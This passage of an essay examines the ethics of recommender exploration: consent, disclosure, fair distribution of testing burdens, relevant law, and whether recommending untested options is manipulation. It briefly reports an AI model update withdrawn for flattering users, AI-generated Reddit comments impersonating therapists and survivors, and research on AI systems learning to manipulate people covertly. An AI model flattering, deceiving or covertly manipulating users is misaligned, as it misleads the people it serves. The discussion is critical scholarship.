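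Much of the burden of Facebook's Explore Feed trial fell on people trying to reach users. According to Global Voices' *Facebook's ‘Explore Feed’ Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017), page owners had to pay to appear in the main feed, and engagement fell drastically for small businesses, charities and political groups that couldn't afford it. News First's *Facebook ends Explore Feed trial* (2018) reports that traffic to smaller media outlets also dropped quickly.

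Facebook ended the test on March 1, 2018 (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*). Surveys had found that people were less satisfied and that the second feed didn't help them connect with friends and family. Mosseri also acknowledged feedback that the test had made important information harder to find and that Facebook hadn't explained the test clearly. Users in the six countries had put up with the design for more than four months while Facebook found out it was a bad idea, and users everywhere else avoided it.

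There can be a good reason to test on a whole country. If Facebook had changed the feed for 1 percent of users everywhere, publishers would hardly have noticed, and the company couldn't have learned how they would respond. But this doesn't explain why the country should be small or poor. Companies find such markets attractive for tests because a failure there costs them little revenue. This is the rule of least total cost again, applied to the company's losses instead of the users'. A user in Cambodia may bring in less advertising money than one in the United States, but losing access to news is no less serious for that person.

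Free users of AI services are in a similar position. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on some American users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest paid plan. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) says that the more expensive plans would have no ads, and that Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, had first launched in India. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for Free and Go users*, free users could turn the ads off if they accepted fewer messages per day, while Go users had to upgrade to avoid them.

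OpenAI's ad test is a less clear case of one group exploring for another. The people who tried the ads were also the ones who would keep seeing them, and the results were mainly useful for serving that group. OpenAI said the ads were meant to support broader access to its more powerful features. The option to refuse the ads protects users, but those who couldn't afford a better plan got a reduced service if they refused.

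Users on cheaper plans don't always get new models and features first, either. OpenAI released its first GPT-6 models to paying customers in September 2026 and brought GPT-6 to free users the following month (News Wire, *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand*, 2026). In November, it tested a version of ChatGPT that merges its Chat and Work modes on selected subscribers to Pro, one of the more expensive plans, according to the Indian news site Jagran (2026).

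In these few examples, paying customers test what people are likely to want, and free users test what they are likely to dislike. Early access to a better model is a benefit as well as a risk, so a tally of each group's burden shouldn't count the two kinds of test equally. A company could check itself by recording, for every test, which groups took part, what they lost or gained, and who used the findings afterward. Any single test in a small market may be easy to justify, but a record of fifty tests would show whether the company keeps choosing the same countries and plans.

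## Deciding what to disclose and when to ask for consent

A company can divide exploration fairly among users without telling any of them about it. In the running example, the recommender may give the second user option B to collect data on it. Whether that user should know this, and be able to refuse, depends partly on how knowing would affect the test.

### Forms of notice and consent

A designer has six main choices, which can also be combined.

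| Form | What the user can do | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Ignore a recommendation, but without knowing why they might want to | Works until users become suspicious |
| General notice ("we sometimes test options") | Distrust the service or leave it | Depends on how often users think it tests |
| Published policy | Work out the odds of being in a test | Works as planned if users reason as the theory assumes |
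| Label on each test | Refuse each test | Stops hidden exploration |
| Opt-out | Avoid all tests by saying so | Little delay if most people stay in |
| Opt-in | Take part only after agreeing | Longer delay, and volunteers may be unusual |

Social media platforms normally run A/B tests without notifying users. These tests compare two versions of something on randomly chosen people. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, users don't consent to the tests and are rarely aware of them.

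Secrecy gains little in the running example, because the best policy that informed users would accept adds only 0.02 to total regret. Companies have the most to gain from hiding their policy when informed users would reject it. Suppose A can only be worth 0.45 or 0.55, so that nobody who knows the policy will ever try B. Tricking the second user into trying B would then leave that user 0.1 worse off on average and the 98 later users 19.6 better off in total.

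A general notice such as "we sometimes test options" is honest but doesn't tell users how often a recommendation is a test. In the example, it makes sense for the second user to follow a recommendation of B if at most one in three such recommendations is a test. A user who guesses that half are tests will refuse, even if the true share is lower. The published policy avoids this by stating the share.

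Opt-out and opt-in systems differ mainly in how many users take part. Suppose A is known to be worth 0.8, and the recommender tests B on the next participant who will follow the recommendation. If 80 percent of users stay in, the later users' total gain falls only from 7.84 to 7.82. If 5 percent opt in, the recommender has to wait for about 19 users on average, and the gain falls to 6.33. If results vary and the recommender needs a hundred tests, those tests would require about 125 users with the opt-out and 2,000 with the opt-in.

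Volunteers may also give misleading results. Meyer, Heck and colleagues warn that people who volunteer may be unusually fond of research. Those who volunteer to try untested restaurants may likewise be more adventurous than most diners, so they may like places that others wouldn't.

### Why a label on each test stops exploration

The recommender suggests B to the second user in 150 of the 200 cities imagined earlier. These are the 100 where A has proved to be worth 0.2, and 50 where A is worth 0.8 and the recommendation is a test. Users who know this policy still have no reason to refuse B, so publishing the policy doesn't stop exploration.

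Suppose the recommender adds "this is a test" in those 50 cities. It tests B only when A is worth 0.8, so a user who sees the label can infer A's value and takes A. In the other 100 cities, the user sees no label, infers that A is worth 0.2, and takes B. These are the same choices as under full disclosure, so average regret rises from 0.52 to 4.22.

The recommender can still disclose testing when the user makes the choice, as long as it puts the same notice on every recommendation of B. The notice "One in three recommendations like this is a test" is true for the second user and reveals nothing beyond the published policy. For the third user, 45 percent of such recommendations are tests, and following the advice is still worthwhile.

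The recommender can also tell people about a test afterward. Once the second user has tried B, finding out can't affect the result. If B needs many tests, the company should wait until they are finished, since an explorer who learns that A was better may tell others who are still deciding. A delayed explanation lets explorers complain, claim compensation or leave, but it doesn't give them a choice about the test.

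A published policy is useful only to the extent that the company follows it. An auditor would have to check that, as with a guaranteed minimum.

### Experiments that no person plans

Bird and colleagues at Microsoft point out that computer scientists have long run large-scale experiments on users, but autonomous systems for experimentation are new. In an ordinary A/B test, a person chooses two versions, a group of users and an end date. An autonomous system, such as a recommender that explores, makes such choices itself as results come in. Bird and colleagues argue that these systems carry distinctive risks that have received too little attention, although companies are trying them out on a massive scale, and that some common remedies work poorly on them.

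In their talk slides, Bird and colleagues apply the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 framework for research on human subjects. *Respect for persons* means protecting users' autonomy, *beneficence* means minimizing their risk, and *justice* means distributing the risk fairly. These principles can conflict. In the running example, a label on each test would give the second user the most control, but it would leave later users without the better option when B is worth 1. Picking the explorer at random spreads the risk fairly but gives that person no say.

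Consent is a poor fit for such systems. A recommender may run thousands of small tests at once, and asking users before each one would be tiresome and self-defeating. An ethics committee would also have no fixed plan to review, because the system uses results as they come in to decide what to test next. The committee could instead review the limits: which options the system may test, on whom, how much a user may lose and when testing must stop.

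A user's consent also can't cover other people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the risks of exploration with those of releasing an untested system, and cites Bird and colleagues for the view that deciding to take such risks is itself an ethical dilemma. One of its cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. No agreement between Uber and its drivers or passengers could have given consent on her behalf. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a navigation app tests a route through a quiet street, because the people who live there haven't accepted the app's terms, though the driver may have.

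### What medical research allows

Doctors who run trials have a standard for when they may assign a patient to a treatment at random, which the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman named *clinical equipoise* in 1987. Experts must genuinely disagree about which treatment is better, though an individual doctor may still have a preference.

Suppose A is a drug worth 0.5. Half the specialists think a new drug, B, has a 60 percent chance of being worth 1, and the others put the chance at 40 percent. A doctor in the second group would be exploring by prescribing B, but the profession as a whole has no basis for preferring A. Equipoise permits this trial, but not the test in the running example, where A has proved to be worth 0.8 and everyone agrees that B averages 0.4. It also doesn't let an algorithm keep assigning a few patients to a drug once the results have convinced the experts that it is worse.

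Equipoise doesn't remove the need to ask patients. They may care about side effects or other differences that the experts have not weighed as they would. American rules do, however, let an ethics board waive consent for some research. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions from the 2009 text:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
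- The waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Researchers couldn't practicably do the study without it.
- Participants get further relevant information afterward, whenever appropriate.

The current rules add that if a study uses identifiable private data, it must be impracticable to do it without them.

These conditions are a useful test for recommenders even where the law doesn't apply them. A film site easily meets the first. A company that gives no notice will have trouble with the third, because publishing the policy has so little downside in the running example. The third condition better supports leaving individual tests unlabeled, since labels would end the exploration. The fourth supports telling explorers afterward, which hardly any recommender does.

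Researchers have also tried asking patients for consent after assigning them to a group. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* reports a public survey in which most people considered this ethical, although somewhat fewer felt comfortable with it in more emotionally charged situations. The scenarios involved a common food supplement, so the answers may not hold for riskier treatments. The method also wouldn't help in the running example, because asking the second user to accept a test of B is the same as labeling it.

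### Whether users owe a turn

Some ethicists think patients sometimes have a duty to contribute to research. In *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) reject the assumption that research and ordinary care are fundamentally different. In a *learning health system*, every hospital would continually learn from the treatment it provides. Health professionals would have to contribute to this learning, and patients would also have "an obligation to contribute to, participate in, and otherwise facilitate" it (quoted in The Incidental Economist).

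Patients have a duty to take part in only some learning activities, and the framework also obliges the health system to respect patients and give each of them the best care. An activity that compromises those obligations needs more oversight and the patient's authorization. A study of medical records usually wouldn't compromise them, and a comparison of two standard drugs that seem equally good might not either. Giving someone B after A has proved to be worth 0.8 would compromise them, because that isn't the best care.

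Even for low-risk studies, the proposal depends on safeguards. In a later commentary, Faden, Beauchamp and Kass wrote that some randomized comparisons of treatments might need only simplified consent, or none, in a mature learning health system. According to Applied Clinical Trials, they added that no system yet had fully developed safeguards. Robert Steel goes further, arguing against restricting compulsory research to minimal risk. Faden and Kass responded to him in *Learning Health Care and the Obligation to Participate in Research* (2022).

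For recommenders, the best argument for such a duty is fair play. People who benefit from others' efforts should do their share, and those who opt out but still use what others discover do not. In the running example, suppose A is worth 0.8 and users don't know their place in the order, from second to hundredth. One user who opts out avoids a 1 in 99 chance of losing 0.4, an average loss of 0.004. If everyone opts out, each user loses 0.075 on average.

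Robert Nozick attacked this principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a story similar to the problem here. Your neighbors set up a public address system, and each of them spends a day entertaining the others with music and stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening. Nozick thought you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because people can't create a debt by giving you something you never asked for.

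His objection is weaker when people seek out the benefit. Someone who opens a restaurant app every week has chosen to use what other diners found and could ask friends instead, but a patient in the only hospital in town has made no such choice. The duty is therefore easiest to defend for optional services like the restaurant app, where it matters least. It also requires that others take their turn trying untested options, which isn't true if a company runs its tests mainly on tourists or users of free plans. Since a private platform keeps much of the profit from what it learns, users might reasonably say that they owe something to each other but nothing to the company.

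Even if users have a duty to take a turn trying untested options, that duty doesn't justify testing on them in secret. People may have a duty to give to charity, but a charity still may not take money from their accounts. The duty is a good reason for a company to ask users to participate, and perhaps to make participation the default.

Another argument is that users would agree to exploration if they didn't know their place in the queue and cared only about their average result. That average is higher when the second user always tries B than under full disclosure.

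Users might not agree to testing if a failure were serious. Suppose B is worth −10 when it fails and A is known to be worth 0.8. Testing B still raises the total for a hundred users by 1.44 on average. A user who could be anywhere from second to hundredth in line gains about 0.015 on average, but has a 0.6 percent chance of getting −10. Many sensible people would refuse, and the positive average doesn't prove them wrong.

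Users who would have agreed also haven't actually done so. But if the argument is sound, a company can ask for their consent. New users could agree at registration to a policy that includes unlabeled tests, before the recommender has any results to hide from them. Patients in blinded drug trials similarly agree not to be told which treatment they are getting. If the second user agreed, they might later regret it, but they would have accepted the risk knowingly. Letting users opt out at any time would protect those who change their minds about the policy as a whole.

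### The Facebook study and its reception

The best-known dispute over consent online concerns a Facebook experiment on emotions. Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment?* reports that Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 English-speaking users between January 11 and 18, 2012, showing some people fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones themselves.

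The results caused an outcry when they were published in 2014. *Bit by Bit* identifies two main complaints: participants had consented only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and no outside body had given the study a meaningful ethical review. PNAS responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which acknowledged questions about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out. Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who designed the study, said its effect on people was the smallest the researchers could detect. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* reports that he also conceded that the benefits might not have justified the anxiety.

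People may have reacted this way because they were in an experiment they knew nothing about, or because of what Facebook did to their feeds. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioral scientist, argues for the second explanation in Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* He says that people would have been even angrier if Facebook had given everyone sadder feeds without running an experiment. A company can avoid most objections by testing only things it could acceptably do to everyone if he is right, but not if people dislike experiments themselves.

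### Whether people object to experiments as such

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of a list of safety precautions. Some read that the director prints the list on all doctors' badges, some that the director puts it on posters in all the rooms, and the rest that the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other to compare the two. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

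A weaker form of the same pattern appeared in six of seven other areas, including genetic testing, retirement plans and self-driving cars. Health professionals reacted much as the public did. Telling people that everyone would later get whichever method worked better made almost no difference.

Consent seems to be part of the explanation. None of the descriptions said whether the people affected had agreed. In the four studies where researchers classified participants' comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with under 1 percent of those who read about a single policy. But a director who puts up posters everywhere doesn't ask for consent either. Another 24 percent objected to "experimenting" on people or treating them like guinea pigs.

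Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*, based on six studies of corporate experiments. When participants accepted all the policies in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal results and no consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they also objected to the experiment, but less than to the policy.

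Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain how Meyer and colleagues could have found an aversion that doesn't exist. Suppose an experiment randomly gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, 30 percent will object to each dessert, but 60 percent will object to the experiment. The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least. Meyer and colleagues had shown each person only one policy, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the ratings of the least-liked policies by pairing answers from different people. Across the seven areas they reanalyzed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less popular policies, so they found no sign of aversion.

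They had other objections to the remaining scenarios. The director who runs the experiment knows two ways to prevent deadly infections but gives each patient only one, for no stated reason. People might object to that rather than to the random assignment.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) answered the statistical criticism in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment still scored below the policy each person liked least.

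| Scenario | Average for the experiment | Average for each person's less-liked policy | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.33 | 3.63 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 3.47 | 3.86 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.17 | 3.65 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.36 | 3.77 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.62 | 3.31 | 42% | 31% |

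The rankings show more division than the averages do. For blood-pressure drugs, most people thought the experiment was the best choice, but those who disliked it disliked it strongly enough to pull its average below the others.

Later replications produced different results partly because researchers changed the question. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, who recruited people in several Western countries and changed the wording and the possible answers. They found experiment aversion only when they repeated one of the original studies exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the exact repetition did replicate the effect, and that the other six studies changed too many things at once to show which change mattered. They add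 that longer descriptions may have made participants less attentive. The criticism is fair, but an effect that disappears when researchers reword the question is a poor guide to how users will react to a real notice.

Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public in 2020 and 2021. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent rated the experiment below both alternatives, and 6 to 35 percent rated it above both. Aversion was lowest for trials of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because it was clear that experts did not yet know the answer. Vogt and colleagues also report that in separate work, substantial shares of people objected even when told that participants would give consent, so asking for consent will satisfy only some critics.

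People may also be more willing to choose an experiment than to call it morally right. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a program that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Respondents could choose one of two ways to encourage households to take part, or an experiment comparing them. The experiment was the morally best choice for 39 percent, but 61 percent said they would choose it or want a policymaker to. In a second study, 500 people voted knowing that one vote, drawn at random, would decide what happened to 200 real households, and 72 percent chose the experiment. So did 67 percent of 75 officials and practitioners.

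These voters were deciding for other people, and some could earn money by using the results to make accurate predictions. The study shows that many people value what they can learn from an experiment, but not that they would volunteer to get the worse option themselves.

A more basic limit is that almost all this research compares options that seem about equally good, whereas exploration means recommending one that looks worse. If the acceptability of an experiment depends on its worst policy, as *Critical Condition* suggests, people can be expected to object to the test in the running example. Nobody would accept sending everyone to B after A had proved to be worth 0.8. People should object less to sending one person there, but they would still object.

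The difference also affects what a company can truthfully say. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that doctors don't know whether A or B is better, and asking if they would help find out. For two equally promising drugs, this is true and inviting. In the running example, the company would have to say that B will probably be worse for the person who tries it, but might be better for everyone.

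### What the law requires

As of late 2026, European law gives users some information about recommenders but no general right to refuse exploration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. Platforms must also describe any settings that let users change those parameters. If exploration regularly decides what people see, it arguably belongs in this explanation, but the Act doesn't require a notice for each test. The rule covers only services that publish material on behalf of their users, such as video-sharing sites and marketplaces.

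The European Commission has designated some platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large. These platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means predicting a person's interests or behavior from their data. Turning off profiling doesn't remove a user from experiments, though it is often assumed to, because a platform can show a random untested video to everyone without knowing anything about them. The untested videos that user sees may even match their interests less well than before.

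The EU's AI Act comes closer to medical rules. Before a company tests a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions ahead of its market release, it generally needs informed consent from the people involved. It must tell them about the test's purpose, its duration and their rights, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The authorities must also approve the testing plan, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act makes an exception for some law-enforcement tests that would be impossible if people had to be asked for consent.

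The Act's consent rules don't apply to most exploration by recommenders. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit, but not ordinary recommenders of films, restaurants or routes. The rules are also limited to temporary tests before a system goes on the market, whereas a recommender usually explores for as long as it is in service. The Act's ban on certain manipulative techniques may still apply to ordinary recommenders.

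In the United States, the federal rules on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, cover research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. A company that tests its own website with its own money is usually outside the Common Rule, which is why the rule did not bind Facebook when it collected the data for its study of emotions. Separate federal rules cover clinical trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, and Maryland applies the federal standards to all human-subjects research in the state.

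Even a hospital or university may not need consent. Meyer and colleagues note that hospitals often classify studies like the one with badges and posters as quality improvement, which the federal research rules don't cover. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* used Meta's testing system to compare ads for COVID-19 vaccination in six countries. The University of Texas ethics board approved the study as exempt. The researchers did not seek consent, because Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only totals.

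A legal study can still draw criticism. Sen and colleagues describe how University of Zurich researchers posted about 1,700 AI-generated comments in a Reddit debating forum in 2024 without telling anyone. Some of the bots posed as therapists or rape survivors. Moderators and Reddit officials condemned the study when they learned of it. The deception was serious enough that people would have objected even if no one had called it an experiment.

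In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor argues that the law's idea of an experiment as a limited activity with a visible group of participants is out of date, because companies now release unfinished software and watch what happens. Taylor wants regulators to count such testing as experimentation. A broad definition would need a threshold, though, because holding every new thumbnail to the standards of a drug trial would produce more consent requests than users would read.

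### What AI assistants tell users about live tests

Companies tell users about some tests of their AI assistants and not others. OpenAI announced the test of advertisements in ChatGPT described earlier, and let users avoid the ads if they gave something up in return. A change in how a model answers is harder for users to notice. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that it had tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. Those users had seemed to like it, but the company withdrew it within days of the release because it flattered people too much. By the time OpenAI publicly explained the test, it was too late for anyone to opt out.

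ChatGPT has also sometimes shown two answers side by side, with a note that the user is giving feedback on a new version, and asked which one they prefer. The note labels an individual test, but it doesn't stop the learning, because the user gets both answers and can use the better one. Trying the new version takes only the time needed to read it. In the running example, a label stops exploration because the second user has to give up A to try B. A service that can show both options at once can disclose every test.

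## Judging whether steering users toward untested options is manipulation

A service that can't show both options side by side has to recommend one. In the running example, the recommender has recorded that A is worth 0.8, and B's expected value is only 0.4. Under the policy described earlier, it still tells the second user to try B half the time. When A is worth 0.2, it always recommends B. The user hears the same words in both cases. Whether recommending B is manipulation when A is worth 0.8 depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about that.

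The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, groups most definitions of manipulation by whether they treat it as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Unless the app keeps repeating its advice, pressure matters little here, because users can ignore the advice without penalty.

### Whether the advice gets around the user's reason

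The clearest example of bypassing reason would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such messages worked. A recommendation of B depends on the user working out that B is as good a choice as A.

Under newer definitions, influence can be manipulative even when it works through a person's reason. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators exploit people's ability to act for reasons, in order to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. This is closer to what the recommender does, since it relies on the user to reason correctly and choose B. Whether the user responded badly is less clear, because B was a sensible choice given what the user knew, but A was better by 0.4 on average in the recommender's records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as an unsettled problem for such definitions, which have to specify which kind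 of reasons they mean. People consult a recommender to benefit from its data, so judging its advice only by what they knew without that data seems too lenient.

### Influence that users can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are both open. People who discover they were manipulated feel "played".

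A user who reads "try B" knows that the service is trying to influence them, but not how A turned out or whether this recommendation is a test. In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) distinguish secrecy about the intent behind an influence from secrecy about its means. A published policy removes most of both kinds of secrecy, because users learn that the service sometimes recommends B to collect data, and how often. Without one, users can't easily find out that the service explores at all.

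The second part of the definition is harder to apply. The weaknesses Susser and colleagues describe include mental shortcuts, emotions and personal circumstances, such as a teenager's insecurity. Not knowing what A is worth is different, since everyone who asks for advice lacks some information. A recommender that learned to run its tests late at night, when tired people are more likely to accept a suggestion, would fit the definition much better.

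However, Susser and colleagues also count deception as a kind of manipulation. In their example, someone who wants the house cleaned falsely tells their partner that their mother is coming to visit. The partner then makes a rational decision based on a false belief. Exploration works the same way if users wrongly believe that every recommendation is the service's best guess for them.

### False beliefs and less accurate ones

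Noggle's own definition belongs to the trickery group. In 1996 he described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, for example by causing a false belief or excessive guilt. In his 2025 version, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can also be a choice against the person's better judgment. A second user who knows the policy makes no such mistake. After hearing "B", they correctly conclude from their evidence that there is a one-in-three chance that A is worth 0.8.

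Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses a stricter standard, calling a message deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. Before the recommendation, the user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A is worth 0.8. Hearing "B" lowers this to 33 percent, while hearing "A" would have raised it to 100 percent. So when A is worth 0.8, "B" is deceptive even if the user reasons perfectly. Sobel gives an example with the same structure, in which a sender always says "B" in one situation and sometimes says it in the other.

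The recommendation would also fail a more lenient test that Sobel considers, which compares the listener's beliefs after the message with their beliefs before it. It is also damaging in his sense, because the message "A" would have led the user to 0.8 instead of an average of 0.4.

These terms describe single messages, and Sobel doesn't treat them as a moral verdict. He points out that listeners may do better with a source that sometimes deceives them than with no source at all. The third user does better, averaging 0.58 compared with 0.50 from A alone, even though 45 percent of the recommendations of B are tests. The second user averages 0.50 either way, so they are sometimes deceived with no average benefit. A designer who finds this objectionable can make the recommender test less often. If it explored one time in ten when A is worth 0.8, the second user's average would also be 0.58.

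### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers wanting them to. It offers four signs of manipulation to look for rather than one definition.

- *Incentives*: the system's training rewards it for changing what people do or think. A recommender that aims at total welfare has such an incentive, because the trial gains later users 7.84 on average and costs the second user 0.4.
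- *Intent*: the system can be understood as planning how its behavior will serve some objective.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: on one definition they discuss, the person would have been better off on balance without the system's action. Here the second user is worse off with probability 0.6, when B proves worthless, and better off with probability 0.4.

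Carroll and colleagues say that if a system does something covert and harmful only while exploring, it seems to have done so by accident. They have in mind a system that discovers a manipulative tactic while trying things at random. In the running example, chance decides when the recommender tests B, but the designer chose the odds and intends the test to happen.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues mention the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good but not as the means to it. The doctrine could excuse the user's loss, because the recommender doesn't need the user to lose anything and its best outcome is that B turns out to be worth 1. But it doesn't excuse concealing that A is worth 0.8, because the recommender needs the user not to know this.

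On covertness, Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it have been persuaded. They leave open whether people need to know how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or merely that it exists.

The table applies these ideas to two users who get the same recommendation when A is worth 0.8.

| Idea of manipulation or deception | User who knows the policy | User who thinks "B" is the best guess |
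|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No |
| Turning reason against the user (Renzo) | Only if the facts count, and not just the user's evidence | Yes |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Mostly no | Yes, through deception |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | No | Yes |
| Deceptive message (Sobel) | Yes | Yes |
| The four marks (Carroll and colleagues) | All but covertness | All four |

Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation can't be strictly defined and that influences are manipulative to different degrees. The features he lists include a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the person, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation. This view fits exploration well, because the same recommendation is less manipulative the more users know about the exploration policy.

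### The defense that the policy could be public

A company can defend the recommendation by saying that the user knows the policy, believes nothing false, can refuse, and has no reason to refuse even with the policy published. The last point is a form of *publicity test*. Kant argued in 1795 that it is wrong to act on a principle affecting other people's rights if openly declaring it would defeat its purpose. Similarly, Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as influence that works only because the person is unaware of how it works.

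The test rules out always sending the second user to B, because users who knew about that policy would refuse it. They would still accept the policy that explores half the time if it were published.

The steering can withstand disclosure only as a general policy, because telling a user "A is worth 0.8, but try B" would persuade no one. Defenders can reply that many acceptable practices are public in general and secret in each case. A railway may announce that inspectors check tickets without announcing which trains they will be on. But an inspector doesn't claim to be advising the passenger, which weakens the comparison. Disclosing the policy also has to include telling users that the advice isn't always meant for their benefit.

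Another defense is that a recommender has to put something first, so it will influence users whatever it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument about framing with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to push a rival job candidate out the door to make the candidate late for the interview.

### What "recommended for you" means to users

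The publicity defense relies on an idealization. Slivkins assumes in his model that every user knows the recommender's policy, but most real users don't. They see "recommended for you" and may well take it to mean "our best guess for you".

A user who reads it this way concludes that A has proved to be worth 0.2, since B would otherwise not be the best guess. They expect to gain 0.2 by switching but lose 0.4 on average. Sobel defines a lie as a statement whose accepted meaning is false, so the recommendation is a lie if people generally understand "recommended for you" as "this looks best for you on our data", but true if they understand it as "our policy picked this for you".

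Trusting users also lack a protection that informed users have. Informed users limit how much the recommender can explore, because they will refuse B if the recommender tests it too often. Trusting users take every recommendation at face value, so they would accept B even if the recommender tested it every time, which would lower the second user's average result from 0.50 to 0.40. A company that keeps to the limit anyway gives trusting users the same average result as informed ones, but it still leaves them with a false belief about the advice.

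The defense therefore holds only to the extent that users understand the policy, which a company can measure. It could ask a random sample of users what they think "recommended for you" means, how often they think a recommendation is a test, and how good they expect the alternative to be. If one in three recommendations of B is a test and most users guess one in a hundred, publishing the policy hasn't informed them.

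The earlier suggestion to compare users who have had the policy explained to them with users who haven't would show whether the misunderstanding affects their choices. Suppose 60 percent of uninformed users accept a recommendation of B, but only 45 percent of informed users do. Then about a quarter of the uninformed users' acceptances depended on not knowing the policy. A third group could see different wording, such as "new here, and few people have tried it". If acceptance hardly changed, the company would have no good reason to keep the misleading phrase.

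Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people beforehand how they would like a system to influence them, and asking afterward whether they approve of what it did. They warn that people tend to say yes to such questions, so a survey should also include users whom the recommender didn't send to an untested option. If the users it did send to one say they feel manipulated at a much higher rate than the others, that would be strong evidence against the defense.

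### Telling exploration from promotion

If B pays the platform a commission and A doesn't, the platform may label B "Recommended for you" either to learn about it or to sell it. Hiding a few such recommendations among many honest ones works for either purpose.

Passing the publicity test doesn't show that the aim is good. From the fourth user on, the recommender has enough data to determine what both options are worth, and honest advice gives each user 0.70 on average. A platform that wanted to sell B could recommend it whenever A is worth 0.2, even if B has proved worthless. It could also recommend a worthless B 58 percent of the time when A is worth 0.8. Users who knew this would still have no reason to reject a recommendation of B, because it is sometimes excellent advice. But their average result would fall to 0.50, the same as without a recommender. Users would lose the whole benefit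 of the platform's data so that the platform could earn commissions.

A policy passes a stricter form of the publicity test if the company would be willing to publish and defend it. A company could easily defend "We sometimes recommend a new restaurant to find out if it is good." It would have trouble defending "We keep recommending restaurants that we know are bad," and customers who read that would look for another service.

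Outsiders can look for several signs of which policy a company really follows.

| What to check | Exploration for users | Promotion for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Which options get extra recommendations | Those with little data that might still be the best | Those that earn the platform the most |
| How the extra recommendations change | They decline as results come in | They follow the commission |
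| What happens to options that fail | The recommender drops them | It keeps recommending them |
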